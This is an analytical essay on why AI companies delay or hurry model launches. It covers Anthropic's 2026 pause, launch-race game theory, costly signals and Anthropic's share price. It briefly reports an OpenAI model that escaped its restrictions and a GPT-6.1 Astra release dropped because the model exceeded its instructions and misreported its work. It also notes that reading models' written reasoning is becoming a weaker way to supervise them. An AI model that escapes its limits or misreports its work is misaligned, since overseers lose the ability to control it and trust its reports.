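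OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. It measures general ability at prediction, which is harder to train for narrowly than a particular exam. But the figure depends on which text the model reads and how the software splits it into pieces, so companies could compare results only if they agreed on both. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at practical work without improving its predictions, so a model could gain dangerous abilities without approaching the limit.

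The essay commits OpenAI to very little. The company will publish its progress on perplexity over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive. It also declared that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and asked every other frontier company to make the same commitment (reproduced in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). But the essay doesn't specify who would judge when a system would take that control away. As Tech Trenches points out, it also sets no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcing body. It didn't delay any model that OpenAI was developing. Thirteen days earlier, the company had released its first model rated High for self-improvement.

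Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluation had come at a "real competitive cost". In an interview that month, Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. He warned that it was becoming harder to supervise models by reading their written reasoning, because advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. OpenAI wants the ability to monitor a model to be the main condition for going past the first threshold. If Brockman is right, that condition could soon become hard to meet.

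OpenAI paused training after a model had escaped its restrictions, while Amodei says that Anthropic paused before anything went wrong with the model it was about to train. If his account is true, Anthropic's pause is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's, but the account is also harder for outsiders to check because there is no incident to investigate.

### Objections and replies

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case against Anthropic's announcement. Outsiders don't know when pretraining was originally due to start and won't see when it does, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The blog raises the same objection to the 14-day waiting period. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capabilities and which as safety, and Amodei did not say that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of them. In the same essay, he warned against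 relying on big technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution". He was arguing for a law, but the warning also applies to his own experiment.

A commenter named Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym, suggested that the delay could be real and still barely set Anthropic back. The company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to their later training, as it would have done anyway. METR's findings make this plausible, because a company with three unreleased models has plenty of useful work for its computers between November and January. It would also explain why smaller-scale work can recover some of the lost time.

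Other commenters thought deception unlikely. Jacob Young replied that if Anthropic was using the announcement as cover, somebody inside would expose it. This is a reasonable argument against an invented delay, because hundreds of people probably know roughly when a large training run was due to begin. It is weaker against an exaggerated delay, since employees may honestly disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Another commenter argued that a fake pause would throw away Anthropic's reputation for a very small gain.

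RogerDearnaley pointed to sacrifices that are harder to explain away, especially moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. He also said that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks without falling behind its closest rival, which made the decision easier. But Google was still launching models, and Amodei could not be sure in November how quickly OpenAI would recover.

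Outside evaluators with an employee's access could settle much of this by reading the training plans and checking which jobs used a new model during its first two weeks. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September, and METR had already spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The company would only have to let an evaluator examine these dates and publish the findings.

A law would bind companies whether or not anyone trusted them, so the objection to it is different. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that rules written for laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories shape the rules and shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches adds that government tests and resident evaluators cost a challenger as much as they cost Anthropic, which has far more money. Amodei's proposal spares small companies because it covers only developers at or near the frontier,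 but a newcomer would have to pay these costs as soon as it became a serious competitor.

This criticism is stronger against the tests than against the waiting period. A 60-day wait imposes a delay rather than fees, and the delay most hurts companies whose newest model is far better at research than their last one, which at present are the leaders. A company that is catching up can learn from what others have shown to be possible, and would gain on the leaders while they waited.

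Le Pogam also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could block it. Anthropic's experience in June, when the government cut off Fable 5 within hours, gives some support to that worry. Amodei would address it by dividing the power. A government agency or a licensed private body would test models, and federal law would set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

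The draft bill that Anthropic had shown to Congress in October, which critics attacked for overriding state law, was much milder. According to Tech Trenches, it let only the Commerce Department seek a court order against a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The blog concludes that the private draft shows what Anthropic really wants. But Amodei may have thought in October that only a weak bill could pass. Or he may have changed his mind after the criticism, since within days of the leak a member of Anthropic's policy team promised to revise the wording on state law. The November essay does not name a bill or a sponsor for the speed limit, so there is no text yet to compare with the draft.

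## What waiting costs when a rival can launch first

Amodei wants a law partly because a company that waits alone loses business to companies that don't. He compared his decision to withhold the first Claude to the prisoner's dilemma. In Perrigo's summary of his reasoning, the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. Whether a company loses by waiting depends on how much it would gain by launching first, how much of the harm from a hurried launch it would bear, and how far ahead it is.

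### A launch game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B have finished equally good models and must each choose between launching now and testing for a few more months. The market is worth 10 units. If both launch at the same time, now or later, each gets 5. If only one launches now, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Every hurried launch also costs each company 2 units, because an accident with a badly tested model brings lawsuits and public distrust to the whole industry.

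| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| A launches now | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A gets 1 unit more by launching now than by waiting, whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 8 − 2 = 6 instead of 5. If B launches, A gets 5 − 4 = 1 instead of 2 − 2 = 0. B faces the same choice, so both launch and get 1 unit each, when they could have had 5 each by waiting.

The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the dilemma arises because the launcher bears only part of the cost of hurrying. Launching now brings a company 3 extra units of sales, so both would wait if a hurried launch cost the launcher more than 3. It costs the launcher only 2 because its rival bears the other 2, and in real life the public bears a good deal more.

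The events of 2022 only partly fit the game. Anthropic waited, OpenAI launched, and Anthropic then launched too, which is the better reply once a rival has launched. But the game assumes that both companies know they are playing it. OpenAI's executives expected a small trial and may not have known much about Claude, and Amodei couldn't know how big the market was.

### What can make waiting pay

A long enough lead removes the dilemma. If B needs six more months to finish its model and A's tests take two, A can wait and still launch first. Even if the delay costs A 1 unit in sales, A gets 7 by waiting and 6 by launching at once, so it should wait even if it considers only its own interests. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Mythos in February 2026.

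Companies face the same choice again with each new generation of models. Suppose each company waits until the other launches early, and then launches early in every later round. Launching early first gains a company 1 unit once, but leaves it 4 units worse off in each later round. If *p* is the chance that another round follows, waiting is at least as good as launching early when 4*p*/(1 − *p*) is at least 1, which requires a *p* of only 20%. But if the other company takes one extra round to notice, the company that launched early gains 1 unit in each of two rounds before its losses begin, and *p* has to reach about 45%.

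Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's dates, and a rival that can't see a delay has no reason to match it. Mutual delay is also harder to sustain if executives think the next model may settle the contest, because they then expect few further rounds of competition.

In June 2026 Anthropic offered a bargain of this kind, saying it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The blogger has called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept" because he expects at least one rival to refuse.

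A binding rule requires less trust. In the example, any penalty above 1 unit for launching early makes waiting the better choice for both companies, regardless of how much they trust each other. But a third company not covered by the rule could launch while A and B wait.

The dilemma would also disappear if customers paid an extra 2 units to a company that had tested properly. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company's essential bet is that safer technology makes more money. Some evidence against this comes from Anthropic itself. In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei complained that biologists joke about how much Claude refuses, and that competitors advertise their looser filters.

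### The race to the precipice

In a better-known model, the danger depends on how close the race is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Whether everyone survives in the model depends on the winner's precautions.

Each team has a capability *c*, somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team values a rival's safe victory no more than a disaster.

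If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. That is worth doing if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to the follower of letting the leader win when enmity is *e*. This holds when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader knows this and sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is larger. Disaster is certain if the teams are level. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% under complete enmity (*e* = 1) and 40% when *e* is 0.5.

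More enmity between teams increases the danger, and more teams can too, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the paper finds that more information can also increase it. Suppose there are two teams, and both enmity (*e*) and the importance of skill relative to cutting corners (μ) equal 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level averages one third, and the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. A team that learns it is far ahead can take more care, but close races are more common than large leads.

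Google's behaviour with Bard fits this result, since it lowered its standards within weeks of seeing what OpenAI had. Knowing how capable a rival is can make a company hurry, but in the repeated launch game a company needs to know that its rival has kept its promise to wait before it will keep waiting too. Evaluators inside companies would therefore do more good by confirming delays than by publishing how strong the unreleased models are.

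Enmity in the model can come from fear of a rival's victory as well as from personal hostility. The worse a company thinks that victory would be, the more risk it will accept to win. In his November essay, Amodei rejected a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

Several of the model's assumptions don't fit the cases since 2022. It has one race and one winner, but AI companies launch repeatedly, and Google recovered from a bad start. It treats the teams' capabilities as fixed, though real companies learn from each other's launches. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but GPT-4's extra training made it more useful as well as safer. In the model, a disaster destroys everything the players value. Most of the harms at issue were far smaller, and in November 2022 OpenAI's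 executives didn't think they were taking a serious risk.

The model is closer to the race Amodei described in autumn 2026, in which AI might soon build its own successor. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's prospectus as an admission that it is in such a race. On his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use its AI to improve its AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails.

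### How a lead runs down

A company that is *L* months ahead of its rival and waits *d* months has a lead of *L* − *d* months left. If *d* is larger than *L*, the rival launches first. This assumes that the rival doesn't change its pace and that each month of waiting delays the launch by a month.

Estimates of *L* vary with the rival. Amodei estimates a few months at most between leading American companies, and six to twelve months between them and Chinese companies. The research institute Epoch AI puts the gap between closed models and the best open ones at about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

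| Assumed lead | Left after a four-month wait | Left after a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (a close American rival) | None; the rival is first by 3 months | None; the rival is first by about 12 days |
| 3 months (a more distant American rival) | None; the rival is first by 1 month | 1.6 months |
| 4 months (open models) | None | 2.6 months |
| 7 months (a rough estimate for Mythos in hacking) | 3 months | 5.6 months |
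| 12 months (the most Amodei usually allows over China) | 8 months | 10.6 months |

Amodei says Mythos was withheld from the public for about four months. If the gap between American companies had been its usual length, a rival would have launched a comparable model before June. No rival is known to have launched one that matched Mythos at hacking, which suggests that its lead was unusually long.

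Anthropic's six-week delay of November 2026 is easier to absorb, but harder to measure because it postponed pretraining and its effect on a launch is uncertain. The effect on Anthropic's competitive position also depends on rivals' delays. If OpenAI lost about six weeks that autumn, as one commenter estimated, Anthropic lost no time relative to OpenAI but the full six weeks relative to Google.

If Congress required a 90-day wait for every generation of models and each wait set American companies back the full three months, they would lose a six-month lead over China in two generations and a twelve-month lead in four. The actual setback would be smaller, because the wait Amodei proposes would not stop all research.

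Amodei has another reason to protect the lead. He repeated to Calvin the founders' view that a company at the frontier has more influence on other companies' standards, so Anthropic would lose influence as well as sales if it lost first place. This view also gives the company a safety reason never to delay a release for very long.

### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic built the same reasoning into its safety framework. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the original duty to pause with one that applies only if Anthropic is leading the frontier and the risk of catastrophe is material, according to the newsletter Memorandum. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

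The arithmetic partly supports Kaplan. If a company has no lead, pausing lets a rival go first and may not make anybody safer. *Racing to the Precipice* still gives a reason to worry, because in its model the danger is greatest when the teams are level, which is when the new condition does not require Anthropic to wait. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would ever have to wait, and it could avoid waiting by judging its own lead too short.

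Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told Perrigo in 2024 that a voluntary process like Anthropic's "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Version 3.0 partly supports his warning, though Kaplan's argument is about rivals, not profit. The delay of November 2026 is evidence against it. Amodei described a narrow gap between companies and no particular danger in the model, so the policy probably didn't require him to wait.

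### Acts that are expensive to fake

Outsiders can learn something about a company's motives by asking what a delay would have cost it if it didn't care about safety. A company that cares only about money waits if the benefit of looking responsible, *B*, is greater than the cost of waiting, *C*. A company that also places a value *V* on avoiding harm waits if *B* + *V* is greater than *C*. A delay therefore distinguishes the two only when *C* is between *B* and *B* + *V*. If *C* is less than *B*, both companies wait, and outsiders can't tell them apart.

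*Decoding Intentions* (2023), the CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner that praised the delay of Claude, sorts costly signals into four types. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, sink a cost at the outset, bear a cost in instalments, or bear an upfront cost that its later conduct may reduce. The first Responsible Scaling Policy tied Anthropic's hands, at least until the company rewrote it. The sales Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos were a sunk cost. Its strict biology filters are closer to an instalment cost, since they frustrate scientists for as long as they are in place.

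*Decoding Intentions* argues that OpenAI also tried to send a costly signal, by frankly describing GPT-4's faults in the model's system card, but that the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. A system card is fairly cheap to write, while a delay loses sales, so Anthropic's delay was the stronger signal even if both companies were sincere.

The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded Toner, then still an OpenAI director, for the paper and told colleagues that it was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner had little to gain from praising a rival at her own company's expense, which makes her judgement more credible. But she already distrusted Altman, and she voted to dismiss him within weeks of the paper's publication. Readers can reasonably trust the paper's description of what the two companies did more than its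 contrast between their motives.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. A company selling shares must disclose what might hurt the buyers, so Anthropic's executives had a legal reason to describe caution as a risk to the business. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, they disclosed the delay to pretraining in the prospectus and warned that pauses could postpone revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. Yeni Şafak also quotes a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't adopt them.

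According to NDTV, the company told investors in the filing that the delay was to protect the weights and other intellectual property from theft. Five weeks later, Amodei gave better alignment as another reason. Both may have been reasons all along, and stolen weights endanger the public as well as the company.

According to Yeni Şafak's report on the prospectus, more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If a model sells well for about six months and rivals' launches determine when that period ends, a six-week delay costs nearly a quarter of its best sales, and a four-month delay costs two thirds. This probably overstates the loss, because a new Claude model often replaces the old one.

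In an earlier draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. In the same draft, it called the returns on its safety spending unclear but said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. Anthropic also told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that they will be right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

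Shareholders have little power to force a launch. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors. Amodei would lose money if the share price fell, but he would probably keep his job.

### The share price on 30 November

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, and closed at $106.45. If the announcement caused the rise, investors rewarded caution, as Clark had hoped.

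There are reasons to doubt that. MSCI, which compiles share indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day. As Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains, such funds must buy the shares in the index whatever they think of the company. The shares had risen about 7% that morning, according to Tech Trenches, so more than half of the gain came later, closer to when the funds had to buy.

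Index buying isn't a complete explanation either. MSCI had announced the addition days earlier, so traders had time to buy in advance. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined another large index in July.

The shares were also volatile. They had touched $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), and had gained 24% by the last close before Amodei's essay, about $91.88. They rose another 8.3% on 3 December. Analysts judge whether a day's move is unusual by comparing it with the share's normal movements, but Anthropic had been trading for only six days, which gave them little to compare with.

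Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month, so the price should already have reflected most of it. The rise was far too large to reflect six weeks' sales. At the flotation price of $83, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, the company had about 18 billion shares, so a rise of $14.57 added about $260 billion to its value. thezvi gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or less than $8 billion for six weeks. At most, the share price shows that investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss.

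If the market did reward the delay, the delay is weaker evidence of Amodei's sincerity. In the terms used above, *B* would have been larger than *C*, and a chief executive who cared only about the share price would have made the same announcement. Clark's bet is in tension with the theory of costly signals, because as safety becomes more profitable, more companies will practise it and their doing so will reveal less about their motives.

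### The cases side by side

The table lists the main decisions from Google's first chatbots to Anthropic's delay in November 2026. If a company never launched the model, the withdrawal column refers to its planned launch.

| Decision | Position against rivals | Stated or reported reason | Could the company withdraw the model? | Delay | Who attests to the chief executive's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
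| Google withholds Meena and LaMDA | Ahead | Safety, fairness, reputation | Yes | Almost three years | Unnamed sources; Pichai's later account |
| First Claude, 2022 | Ahead of public chatbots | Fear of a race; safety research | Yes | About six months | Amodei |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | No strong public rival | Learning from users | Yes | None | Lightcap |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Ahead | Safety tests | Yes | Up to seven months | Altman, speaking of the company |
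| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Far behind in search | Competing with Google | Yes | None | Nadella |
| Bard, 2023 | Behind | Possible leaks | Yes | None; hurried | Pichai on the timing; nobody on the reviewers |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Behind | Faster progress through openness | No | None | LeCun |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | At or near the front | Ready, says OpenAI | Yes | None; tests squeezed | Nobody by name |
| Behemoth, 2025 | Behind | Weak results | No, if open | Never released | Nobody |
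| R2, 2025 | Behind | Weak results; chips | No, if open | From May 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Near the front | None given | Yes | None | Musk on the date |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | New to recent open models | Safety tests | No | About three weeks | Altman |
| GPT-5.2, 2025 | Under pressure from Gemini 3 | Long planned, says OpenAI | Yes | None; perhaps hurried | Altman's memo, on the emergency |
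| Avocado, 2026 | Behind | Weak results | Yes | A month or more | Nobody |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Ahead | Hacking ability | Yes | Nine weeks to four months | Amodei |
| Muse agent, 2026 | Behind | Security | Yes | Several months | Zuckerberg, speaking of the company |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | At or near the front | Hacking ability | Yes | Days, for most business users | Nobody |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | At or near the front | Exceeded its instructions; misreported its work | Yes | Dropped | Nobody |
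| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | At or near the front | None known | Yes | Perhaps two weeks | Nobody |
| Anthropic's pauses, November 2026 | At or near the front | Security, alignment, misuse | Yes | At least six weeks for training; open-ended for releases | Amodei |

In seven of the nine decisions to delay or restrict a release for safety reasons, the company was leading or close to it. The exceptions were gpt-oss and the Muse agent. All three delays for weak results happened at companies that were behind. Companies trying to catch up hurried out Bard and the Bing chatbot, though GPT-4o shows that a leader can hurry too. The launch game predicts roughly this pattern, since a company with a lead loses less by waiting.

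Companies' decisions to delay a launch depended less than one might expect on whether they could undo it. Meta published Llama 2 without a known delay, and of the three open models that companies held back, they delayed only gpt-oss for a stated safety reason.

The evidence about the chief executives is also skewed toward the safety cases. The chief executive has publicly explained or defended the delay in seven of the nine safety cases, but none is known to have done so for the three quality delays.

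That imbalance could produce the whole pattern. Suppose companies had delayed 40 models, 20 at leaders and 20 at companies that were behind, and that half the delays in each group were for safety and half for quality. Being ahead would then have no connection with caution. Now suppose that the public hears about 80% of the leaders' safety delays, because the companies announce them, and 80% of the quality delays at companies that are behind, because reporters want to know what went wrong. If only 20% of the other delays come out, the known cases look like this:

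| | Known safety delays | Known quality delays |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 8 | 2 |
| Companies that are behind | 2 | 8 |

Those percentages are guesses, but the direction is plausible. A leader that holds back a disappointing model still has the best one on sale, so few people ask about the one it withheld. The public also usually learns that a launch was hurried only when employees object or something goes wrong. To rule this explanation out, researchers would need a complete list of the models each company has trained, with the reason for every delay. METR discovered unreleased models at Anthropic, which shows that outsiders with enough access could start to compile such a list.
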